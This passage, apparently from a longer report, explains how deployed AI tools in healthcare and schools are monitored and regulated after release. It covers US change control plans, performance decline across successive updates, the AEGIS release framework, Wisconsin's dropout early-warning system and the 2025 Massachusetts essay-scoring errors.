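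Updates meant to help can also do harm. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 patients who have a condition, 900 adults and 100 children, and catches 80% of cases in each group. After the maker retrains it, it catches 774 of the adults (86%) but only 50 of the children. Overall sensitivity rises from 80% to 82.4%, which looks like an improvement, but the model now misses 30 more children. Retraining can also introduce errors when a model's own alerts have affected the data. For example, if its alerts have kept high-risk patients well, the retrained model may rate similar patients as low risk.

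### The US change control plan

A US maker must normally send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new application before changing an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its intended changes in an application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again.

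The FDA's current guidance dates from August 2025. It divides the plan into three parts, which Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) list in *AEGIS*:

- The description of modifications specifies which changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

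Suppose the maker of a breast-screening tool expects clinics to upgrade their scanners. Its plan could allow a new recall threshold for each version of the scanner software, provided the tool still catches at least 90% of known cancers in a separate sample. After an upgrade, the maker could collect the images, set the threshold, run the test and release the update without a new application. If the tool caught only 85%, the maker could not release the update under the plan. The maker would need a new application to offer the tool for women who already have a lump, because the FDA authorised it for a different use.

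An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps staff who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, together with a plan for later changes.

The guidance isn't legally binding and leaves difficult choices to makers. Afdideh and colleagues note that US and EU rules do not specify which measurements should trigger an update or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Makers also have an incentive to describe their future changes as broadly as the FDA will allow, as Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) observe in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

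In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. It accepted comments until 1 December 2025. The request created no new duties for makers or hospitals.

The EU has no direct equivalent of the US plan. Under its AI Act, changes that the provider specified in advance need not trigger a new assessment. But medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has no such procedure, so a manufacturer whose plan is authorised in the US may still need a separate assessment to release the same update in Europe.

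### How small losses add up

Suppose a plan lets the maker release any update that lowers the AUC by no more than 0.02 compared with the version it replaces. The original has an AUC of 0.85, and each of five successive updates lowers it by 0.015.

| Version | AUC | Loss against previous version | Loss against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.850 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 0.835 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
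| Update 2 | 0.820 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Update 3 | 0.805 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Update 4 | 0.790 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| Update 5 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

Every update passes, but by the fifth, the model ranks 22.5% of patient pairs in the wrong order, up from 15%.

Feng and colleagues call this decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. A drug can be approved if it is not much worse than an existing drug, and can then become the standard for the next one. The problem is more pressing with software because a maker can propose a new version every month.

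A manufacturer may release a worse version without knowing it, since a small loss in performance is hard to measure. It may also have reasons to change the product that are unrelated to patients. Feng and colleagues mention manufacturers that altered products to extend a patent or to make comparison harder for competitors.

Their own definition of an acceptable update is stricter than the rule in the example. The new version must be better on at least one measure and not much worse on any other. If the measures are sensitivity and specificity, this definition still permits a decline. Five updates could each raise specificity by 0.1 points and lower sensitivity by 1.5 points, which would raise specificity by half a point in total and lower sensitivity from 85% to 77.5%.

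### Comparing with a fixed original

The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the original. With the same limit of 0.02, update 1 passes, but update 2 fails because it has lost 0.03 in total. If the maker could measure AUC exactly, no released version could fall below 0.83.

Comparing updates only with the original version can become too easy a test. If a good update raises the AUC to 0.90, a later one with an AUC of 0.84 would still pass, even though it is slightly worse than the original. The maker can prevent this by comparing each update with both the original and the version now in use.

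Repeated testing also produces mistakes, whichever version serves as the standard. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is slightly too poor. If the maker proposes 20 such versions and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Feng and colleagues therefore don't regard the fixed original as sufficient. In their simulations, performance regularly declined under simple approval policies that did not limit the total number of errors. The simulated patients stayed the same over time, so the approvals caused the decline.

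The researchers designed two policies that do control errors across the whole series. Both use a method called alpha-investing, in which each test uses up some of the permitted risk of error and each approval restores some. These policies reduced the decline while still approving most of the useful updates that simpler policies would have approved. However, they were designed for a stable population, and the mix of patients at a hospital changes.

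If a maker tests many versions on the same old records, one may do well by luck. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each version on patients whose data arrive after the maker has proposed it. The maker then also has to run the original version on the new patients, or it can't tell whether the update is worse or the patients are harder to assess.

### AEGIS: written rules for each release

Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet built AEGIS to turn such comparisons into decisions, and described it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. AEGIS tests every new version on a fixed "golden" set of patients that the maker never uses for training. It also tests the deployed version on the latest batch of patients.

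For a new version, the software checks the conditions below in order and stops at the first one that applies. The researchers chose the limits for a sepsis model.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points lower than in the first approved version |
| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have changed, or there is a concern about fairness or how the model reaches its predictions |
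| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm sounds if the version hospitals are already using performs too poorly on the latest patients or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have changed. AEGIS can therefore approve a new version while warning about the old one. The most serious result is an alarm together with a rejection of the new version, because the current version may be unsafe and there is no replacement. A hospital would then have to consider restricting the system or switching it off.

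#### The sepsis test

Afdideh and colleagues used intensive-care records from 20,336 patients at one hospital and set aside 4,067 of them as the golden set. They trained 11 versions of a sepsis model, adding data each time. From the seventh version on, they chose or altered the data to produce particular decisions.

| Version | Data added | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Ordinary data from the first hospital | 72–75% | Approve |
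| 7 | A batch with half its patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval |
| 8 | Ordinary data | 70.2% | Clinical review |
| 9 | 100 patients with distorted measurements | 69.7% | Approve, with alarm |
| 10 | Ordinary data | 82.4% | Approve |
| 11 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Reject, with alarm |

In an earlier preprint, Afdideh and colleagues explain that they severely corrupted the last batch by reversing the recorded outcome for 80% of the patients with sepsis and 30% of those without it, and by adding random noise to every input. The new model missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the first version, so a rule based only on AUC would have approved it.

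The test shows that the software can produce all four decisions and the alarm, but it is weaker evidence that the decisions are good. Version 8 went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below the first version's. Version 9 was 2.6 points below and should have gone to review under the same rule, but AEGIS approved it. The published paper links this to a "deferral" that applies when the alarm sounds. The main decision table doesn't include that exception, so two makers following the table could reach different decisions.

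Version 10 also passed, although its specificity was 85.6%, down from 93.3% in the first version. It would wrongly flag 144 of every 1,000 patients without sepsis, compared with 67 before. The minimum specificity was 60%, and only sensitivity was compared with the first version's. A hospital using these limits could approve an update that doubled the false alarms its nurses receive.

The researchers ran a fairer test of the drift measure by comparing unaltered data from real patients at the two hospitals. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the values of each of 34 inputs had changed, then calculated the share of inputs that had.

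| Patients per batch | Average share of inputs that differed at the second hospital | Batches from the second hospital above the 30% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 0% |
| 200 | 27% | 11% |
| 500 | 40% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 100% |

No batch from the original hospital crossed the limit. But an intensive-care unit that admits 50 patients a month would need 10 months to reach 500 patients. A lower limit could give an earlier warning, because the two hospitals' scores differed clearly even in batches of 100.

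The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row, but the share rose with batch size because larger samples reveal smaller differences. A limit is therefore meaningful only for a particular batch size. None of the batches reached the 90% needed for an alarm. AEGIS also has no specific response to scores between 70% and 90%, which the researchers describe as a deliberate buffer.

This measure covers only the inputs, so it can't detect concept drift. The check of the current version's accuracy could detect it, once the hospital knew which patients had developed sepsis.

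#### The brain-tumour test

The second test used software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The researchers used the Dice score, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines), to measure how much the software's outline overlapped with an expert's. The golden set had 200 scans, all taken after treatment.

AEGIS rejected the first two of 12 versions because they scored below the minimum of 0.676, then approved the next five. The seventh scored 0.742. By then the researchers had begun to add scans taken before surgery to the training data, and the next five versions scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. AEGIS rejected all five because none matched the seventh.

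These rejections depended on a rule that allowed no loss. The researchers found that with a tolerance just above 0.019, AEGIS would have approved all five versions, because each approved version becomes the standard for the next. The score would have fallen by 0.044 in total, although no single update lost more than about 0.019. Feng and colleagues warned about this decline, which here arises from real scans. The fixed minimum would not have stopped it, since the last version still scored above 0.676.

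Rejecting the five versions was less clearly right. While the score on the golden set fell, the score on new scans taken before surgery rose from 0.892 for the seventh version to 0.931 for the eleventh. Some of the rise may reflect easier scans, since each batch contained different patients. Still, a hospital that mostly used the software before surgery might have preferred one of the rejected versions, because testing on a golden set protects only the kinds of patients the set contains.

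Afdideh and colleagues did not evaluate AEGIS clinically. They worked with old records, used models that are not meant for patients, and describe their limits as illustrative. Nobody has yet shown that AEGIS improves patients' outcomes or catches faults in a system hospitals are using. AEGIS can't authorise an update, since makers still have to follow the regulators' procedures.

### What incident reports catch

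Without a system like AEGIS, regulators depend heavily on people noticing failures and reporting them. US makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause either. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

Babic and colleagues studied the resulting database, known as MAUDE. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the study covered 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found the system inadequate for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. That is little more than one event per device over as long as 14 years. On its own, the low count could mean either that the devices were very safe or that staff reported few of the problems.

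Incident reports suit sudden, visible failures, such as software that attaches a result to the wrong patient, but not gradual decline, or drift. If a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, it misses 50 of every 100 patients with sepsis instead of 40. Each miss looks like the ones doctors expected from the start, so no single case shows the change. The US system doesn't count drift as an adverse event, and a regulator might receive no report of it even if every hospital followed the rules.

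Few makers have publicly filled this gap with their own monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools. The review may have missed unpublished plans, but a hospital can't check what a maker will look for if the plan is unpublished.

Evidence of benefit is also scarce before devices go on sale. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the devices the FDA had authorised by early December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Death rates are a poor test for some devices, such as software that measures an organ on a scan. Even so, most hospitals have no measured benefit to compare with their own patients' outcomes after launch.

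In Europe, it can be hard to identify which medical devices use AI. Newsbeast describes a study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database. Researchers found that 386 of the products used AI, but the database revealed this for only 28 of them. Anyone who searched the database for AI products to count their incidents would miss most of the devices.

### Who has to monitor and report

Medical device law puts most duties on makers. The EU's AI Act will add duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, including hospitals and schools.

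| | Makers | Hospitals and schools | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device-reporting rules | Report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Hospitals report deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days | Already in force |
| British surveillance regulations | Follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest | None under these regulations | 16 June 2025 |
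| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest | Depends on national rules | 26 May 2021 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents | Monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 for education, 2 August 2028 for medical devices |

The British regulations apply in England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Both British and EU law also require makers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. These trend reports could reveal a gradual decline in performance that no single incident report would show, but only if staff record each error as an incident. If a radiologist corrects an AI finding without recording the error, the maker cannot count it.

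Britain plans to go further. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. According to Eastern Eye, the 44 proposals include continuous monitoring after approval, powers to withdraw approval from products that stop working well, and penalties for developers whose products fall below the required standard. Clinicians could also try new models under close supervision before wider use.

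Agência Brasil's *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The government expects to publish a draft plan by the end of the year and a full one, with deadlines for each change, by spring 2027. The MHRA will invite applications for a new phase of its AI Airlock programme focused on monitoring devices in clinical use. The 2025 regulations apply until the law changes. Continuous monitoring would require both new powers for the regulator and data from hospitals, which hold the diagnoses and outcomes that show whether a device is right.

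### The EU's rules for AI in schools

The AI Act treats some uses of AI in education as high-risk, which brings them under rules similar to those for medical devices. It covers systems used to decide who is admitted to a school or course, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Evaluating learning includes grading essays, and it also includes tutoring software that uses a pupil's answers to choose the next lesson. A chatbot that only answers questions may fall outside the category. The Act doesn't name dropout prediction, so whether it counts as high-risk may depend on how a school uses the score.

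The vendor of a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The school, as the deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the school has reason to think the system endangers pupils' health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities. Public schools must also assess the likely effects on people's rights before first using the system.

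Suppose an essay grader starts giving pupils who are still learning the language half a point less than teachers would. A school would notice only if it compared the software's marks with teachers' marks for those pupils. The Act ties the school's monitoring to the vendor's instructions, so if these don't mention such a comparison, a school could follow them carefully and miss the problem. The bias might count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a drop in accuracy for all pupils might not have to be reported.

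Schools must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require a different period. That is long enough to investigate a disputed exam mark, but a school that predicted whether a twelve-year-old would graduate would need the record for about six years to check the prediction.

Most of these duties have not started. They were due to apply to education from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to monitor AI systems that grade pupils begins in December 2027. Since 2 February 2025, however, the EU has banned schools from using AI that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

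## Wisconsin's dropout prediction system

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It ranked pupils fairly accurately, but a study of more than 200,000 of them could not establish whether the warnings helped anyone graduate. The state kept no systematic record of what schools did for the pupils it flagged. In a randomised trial, a programme that also gave schools a procedure for responding to warnings reduced absence and course failures within a year, but did not put more pupils on track to graduate.

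### What schools saw and what they were asked to do

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the model's main inputs, all from the previous school year: attendance, days of suspension or expulsion, changes of school, and test results in English and mathematics. The model also used the pupil's school and demographic details. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 40 inputs, including race, gender and family income. The model scored pupils in grades 6 to 9, so its data came from grades 5 to 8.

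The score ran from 0 to 100 and estimated a pupil's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. Each score had a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and the state set a threshold of 78.5. A pupil was high-risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low-risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise. With a margin of 3, a score of 74 meant high risk, 77 moderate and 83 low. Each year about 11% of pupils were labeled high-risk and 6% moderate-risk.

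Staff had to log in to a state website to see the results. From 2018 to 2021, about two-thirds of districts did so at least once a year. The site also rated each pupil's attendance, behaviour, school moves and test results separately. Missing more than 20 days of school, for example, put a pupil in the top risk tier for attendance.

School counsellors mainly used the scores to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The state recommended starting with the high-risk group and adding more recent local information. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction compared a score to a car's "check engine" light, a sign that someone should take a closer look. But the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on what to do next, according to Liu and colleagues, who cite the journalist Todd Feathers.

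### A model that was always years behind

The state had to train the model on pupils whose outcomes it already knew. To predict outcomes for eighth-graders in 2020–21, it used the five most recent year groups that had reached graduation age, who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16.

The gap is a year longer for seventh-graders. A girl who started seventh grade in autumn 2020 was due to graduate in summer 2026. The newest comparable pupils with known outcomes had been in seventh grade in 2014–15, years before Covid-19 closed Wisconsin's schools. If the pandemic changed how strongly absence predicted dropping out, the model could not reflect this until pupils who had lived through it reached graduation age. The state withdrew the scores before it could check the girl's prediction.

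Problems with the inputs showed up much sooner. Pupils took no state exams in spring 2020, so the department reused results from 2018–19, and an eighth-grader's score in 2020–21 depended on a test from sixth grade. The switch to a new exam in 2016–17 had widened the margins of error, which moved more pupils into the moderate group. The department could notice and publish both problems without waiting for pupils to graduate, but it could not yet measure how much the problems had reduced accuracy.

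### How well it predicted

Perdomo and colleagues checked the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders, who were due to graduate between 2018 and 2021. The AUC was 0.80. An early estimate by Jared Knowles, the system's developer, had been 0.86. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils. For 1,000 pupils, those rates give roughly these numbers:

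| Label | Graduated on time | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 77 | 33 | 110 |
| Moderate risk | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Low risk | 805 | 25 | 830 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The total is slightly above Wisconsin's overall graduation rate of about 90%, so the table is only approximate. It implies that about half of the pupils who failed to graduate on time had the high-risk label, and that about 70% of the pupils with the label graduated anyway. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been accurate warnings that prompted a school to help the pupil graduate.

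The scores also understated pupils' chances of graduating. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant 60% of similar pupils had graduated on time. In fact, about 80% of non-white pupils with that score graduated, as did the same share of white pupils with a score of only about 35. A counsellor who used the scores only to rank pupils could ignore this error, but one who took them literally would have expected far too many pupils to fail to graduate.

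### False alarms and race

The Markup, a technology news site, investigated the system in 2023. Its follow-up, *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), summarises the investigation's findings that the algorithms "don't work" and may be worsening educators' views of pupils of colour. Route Fifty's account of the investigation reports that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones.

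Perdomo and colleagues found that white pupils got worse scores than non-white pupils who were equally likely to graduate. This seems to be the opposite of the previous finding, but both can be true. The example below uses graduation rates close to Wisconsin's in 2019–20, and the other numbers are invented.

| | 1,000 white pupils | 1,000 Black pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
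| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 400 |
| Labelled high-risk but graduate | 38 | 240 |
| Share of high-risk pupils who graduate | 76% | 60% |
| Share of graduates who had been labelled high-risk | 4% | 32% |

High-risk labels are wrong more often for white pupils here, but Black pupils who graduate are eight times as likely as white graduates to have received one. Which figure matters more depends on what the label leads to. If it brings tutoring, the scores disadvantage Black pupils, because white pupils with the same prospects get priority. If it only lowers teachers' expectations, it mainly harms the 240 Black pupils who would have graduated. Without records of how schools responded, the state could not tell which problem it had.

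### Comparing pupils on either side of the threshold

Pupils labelled high-risk graduate less often than others because the system gives the label to pupils who are likely to drop out, so comparing the two groups can't show whether the label helps. Perdomo and colleagues instead used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off.

The system labels pupils high-risk if their score plus margin is below 78.5. A pupil at 78.4 gets the label and a pupil at 78.6 does not, even though their prospects are almost the same and it is close to chance which of them falls below the cut-off. If pupils just below the cut-off graduate clearly more often than those just above it, the label is the likely reason.

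Graduation rates rise gently with the score anyway, so the researchers fitted a straight line on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the lines where they meet it:

chance of graduating = α + τH + γd + βdH

Here d is the pupil's distance from the cut-off, and H is 1 for pupils below it and 0 for the rest. The chance that a moderate-risk pupil at the cut-off graduates is α. The slope is γ above the cut-off and γ + β below it, and τ is the effect of the label. If the line for pupils above the cut-off reaches it at 80% and the line for pupils below reaches it at 85%, τ is 5 percentage points.

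The researchers used only pupils within 1 point of a cut-off, in districts that logged in regularly.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the same as the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. Still, saying the labels "don't work" overstates this evidence, because the estimates are in the direction of a benefit.

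The researchers would need about 7,700 pupils this close to the high-risk cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.8 points. Four year groups supplied 1,888, so at that rate they would need about 16 year groups.

The method could also miss a real benefit, because the system could help pupils without causing a jump at 78.5. A counsellor who looked at the actual scores would treat 78.4 and 78.6 alike, and schools could choose their own threshold. The log-in check is also weak, because the records start in 2018 and these pupils were in eighth grade from 2013–14 to 2016–17. A district that used the site regularly later may have ignored it when their scores came out.

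### The state's reply and the end of the scores

After The Markup's investigation, the department defended the purpose of DEWS. PBS Wisconsin quoted the department as saying that the system used the past to predict the future "all in order to change course in the present". But the evidence was too imprecise to show that the system had worked.

The uncertain result also mattered legally. In September, The Markup (2023) quoted Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, as saying that US civil-rights law requires governments that take race into account to do so in a way that is "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout might be such an interest, but using race for that purpose is hard to justify if the labels don't prevent dropout.

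On 12 October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores, along with those of a related system that predicted readiness for college and work. In its letter to school districts, the department called this a pause while it explored tools that would "meet the current needs of school staff". The department did not mention race, false alarms or the study in the letter, so it is unclear whether the criticism prompted the decision. In August 2026 its website still had the notice that scores were unavailable.

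Nobody yet knows whether the withdrawal helped or harmed pupils. The first pupils to enter high school after the withdrawal did so in autumn 2024 and are due to graduate in 2028.

### Accurate predictions and useful ones

An accurate prediction is useful only if it leads staff to do something better than they would have done without it. If a counsellor already knows that a boy missed 40 days of school last year, an accurate high-risk label may give her no new information. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a pupil's results doesn't improve them unless someone acts, for example by arranging tutoring or financial support.

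A risk score also gives little guidance on how to help a pupil. Suppose two pupils score 60, one because she stays at home to look after her brother and the other because he can't follow algebra. Tutoring might help him but probably won't get her to school. The separate ratings on the state's website would show that her problem was attendance, but not why she was absent.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the available data for about 160,000 pupils, and another only on facts about the pupils' schools and districts, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils. Of the 11% of pupils that the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% that the school-and-district model rated most at risk.

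The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. If extra help raises anyone's chance of graduating by 5 points, giving it to 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates. This assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate. If help instead rescues one in eight of those who would otherwise fail to graduate, individual scores would be worth having, because the full model's 1,000 pupils include 390 of them and the simpler model's include 320, so about 49 more pupils would graduate in the first group and 40 in the second. The simpler model's group could also benefit more, since its pupils had better test scores and attendance and might need less help to succeed.

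The simpler model gives every pupil in the same school the same score, so it overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. But it directs attention to changes that benefit a whole school, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. One student who had attended schools on the north side of Milwaukee told The Markup that the state should use its predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children. Perdomo and colleagues caution that the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and may not hold in places like New York City.

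Liu and colleagues report that the state did not systematically collect information on what help flagged pupils received. If a flagged pupil dropped out, the state could not tell whether the school had never opened the list, had opened it but had no tutor to offer, or had provided tutoring that failed. These problems need different remedies, and a more accurate model would not fix any of them. Stanford, by contrast, could fix the workflow around its artery-disease model because it had measured the steps between the flag and the examination.

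Many US schools had the same gap. The US Department of Education's *Early Warning Systems* reports that 52% of high schools had an early warning system in 2014–15. Of those, 51% said their system had only limited coordination with other school services.

### A programme with a procedure for responding

The Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) is a process for acting on warnings in schools. AIR (2024), a US research organisation, lists seven steps: staff decide who is responsible, use a data tool, review the warnings, interpret them, assign help, monitor whether it works, and evaluate the whole process. Wisconsin was aware of the approach. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) discusses a proposal to add an EWIMS dashboard to DEWS.

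Faria, Sorensen and colleagues tested EWIMS in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states (*Getting students on track for graduation*, 2017). They randomly assigned 37 schools to start using it in 2014–15 and 36 to carry on as usual for a year. The schools had 37,671 pupils in their first or second year of high school.

| Pupils who | EWIMS schools | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
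| Missed at least 10% of school | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a low grade average | 17% | 19% | No |
| Were suspended | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

The trial gives only limited support for the idea that EWIMS succeeded because its schools responded to the warnings and Wisconsin's schools did not. EWIMS schools were more likely to have a team dedicated to at-risk pupils, but they did not offer more or different kinds of help than the other schools, and they didn't review data more often. According to REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, only two schools carried out the full procedure to a moderate or high standard, and eight abandoned it during the year. Staff lacked time, colleagues left, and schools had trouble importing data. The teams may have directed the same help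 to pupils who needed it more, but Faria and colleagues could not identify what caused the improvements.

A second trial put more staff time into the response and got weaker results. *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested giving high schools a half-time staff member to monitor ninth-graders and arrange help. The study of 41 schools found no significant difference in attendance or course credits, the two outcomes chosen in advance. Fewer pupils were chronically absent, as in the EWIMS trial, but the difference in course failures was not significant.

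Much of the contrast with Wisconsin may come from what the researchers measured. Faria and colleagues looked at absence and course grades within a year, while Perdomo and colleagues looked at graduation several years later. EWIMS made no difference to whether pupils had enough credits, the measure closest to graduation. Wisconsin's labels might also have reduced absence in the following year, but Perdomo and colleagues did not test for that. Absence and course failure are proxies for graduation, and the evidence linking them to it is correlational. If a pupil is absent because she has already decided to leave, getting her to attend more often may not change her mind.

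The age of the data may matter too. DEWS relied on the previous year's records, so a pupil who stopped attending in October would look no different until the following year. Montana's schools can upload current attendance and grades to the state's system, which doesn't use race or family income. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, found that graduation improved more in schools that used the system intensively than in schools that hadn't adopted it. But schools chose how much to use it, and a principal who uploads data every few weeks may be doing other things to keep pupils in school. The lead author also works for the state agency that built the system.

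Average results can hide differences between groups of pupils. Education Research Report's *Effect of Early Warning System on Student Absence* (2024) describes a regression-discontinuity study in a large urban district, where warnings reduced chronic absence among better-off pupils but had no significant effect on disadvantaged ones. A phone call from a counsellor may not be enough if poorer pupils miss school because of unstable housing or unreliable transport.

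A state could find out much sooner whether its help works if it used a lottery to decide who gets it. When schools have more high-risk pupils than tutoring places, drawing names is a fair way to fill the places and creates two comparable groups. If tutoring raised the graduation rate from 70% to 75%, about 1,250 pupils in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wisconsin labelled some 7,000 eighth-graders high-risk every year, so one year group would have been enough. The state would still have waited nearly five years for the graduation figures, but it could have compared the two groups' attendance by the following summer.

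## Automated essay scoring in Massachusetts

In 2025, software gave wrong marks to about 1,400 essays in Massachusetts' state tests. A teacher noticed before the state or its contractor did, although human markers re-mark a tenth of the essays as a check. Wisconsin had to wait years to learn whether a dropout prediction was right, but a trained marker can re-mark an essay in minutes, so a delay in learning the right answer can't explain why the checks missed these errors. Essay marking is also simpler to monitor than some other uses of AI because neither the mark nor anything the school does afterwards changes the essay or the mark it deserves.

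### The 2025 errors

The essays were part of the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), which the company Cognia scores under contract. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell saw that some pupils' marks didn't match their essays and told the principal and district leaders, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, found that the scores on two essays were off by one and two points. She gave a 6 to a third essay that had originally received 0 out of 7.

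The state's education department said that a "technical issue" had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. Cognia investigated and had the affected essays re-marked. The state said that the spread of marks in random batches of essays was also checked again. According to the department, the problem was resolved by early August, two or three weeks after the teacher's report and before the official results in late September. The department's figures average nearly ten essays per district, although Boston.com reported that one or two pupils were affected in each.

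The department did not explain what had gone wrong, and Cognia does not appear to have published an explanation. ClassCloud, an education AI company, claims in a newsletter that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the software had penalised pupils for quoting the reading passage without quotation marks. This could help explain the problem, but the account is second-hand.

The missing explanation also matters in Rhode Island, where pupils take the same tests under licence. The *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (Cognia and Rhode Island Department of Education, 2026) lists Project Essay Grade as the scoring software. Unless Cognia has told Rhode Island privately what failed, the state can't easily check its own essays for the same fault.

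### How states check the software

Massachusetts tested automated scoring before relying on it. The department's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) describes a pilot on one essay question from the 2017 tests, followed by a larger trial on the 2018 tests. The software re-marked nearly 400,000 answers after pupils had received their results, so its marks affected nobody, as in shadow mode. It met or exceeded the state's criteria on nearly all measures. But developers have to calibrate such software again for each question, so good results in 2018 could not rule out a fault in 2025.

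The department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains the current process. Trained markers mark thousands of essays, and the software learns to reproduce their marks. The state's contractor tests the software on other essays that humans have marked. In grades 3 to 8, the software then gives every essay its first mark, and humans re-mark 10% of the essays. In grade 10, every essay gets one mark from the software and one from a human.

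Texas also combines human and automated marking. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, lists the limits the state uses to judge whether the two agree.

| Measure | What it compares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of essays to which software and human give the same mark | No more than 5.25 points below the agreement between two humans |
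| Quadratic weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with large differences counting more | No more than 0.10 below the figure for two humans, or at least 0.7 for an essay's total mark |
| Standardised mean difference | Gap between the average marks, divided by their standard deviation | No more than 0.15 in either direction |

Quadratic weighted kappa, or κ, compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

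κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) / (average squared difference if the same marks were paired at random)

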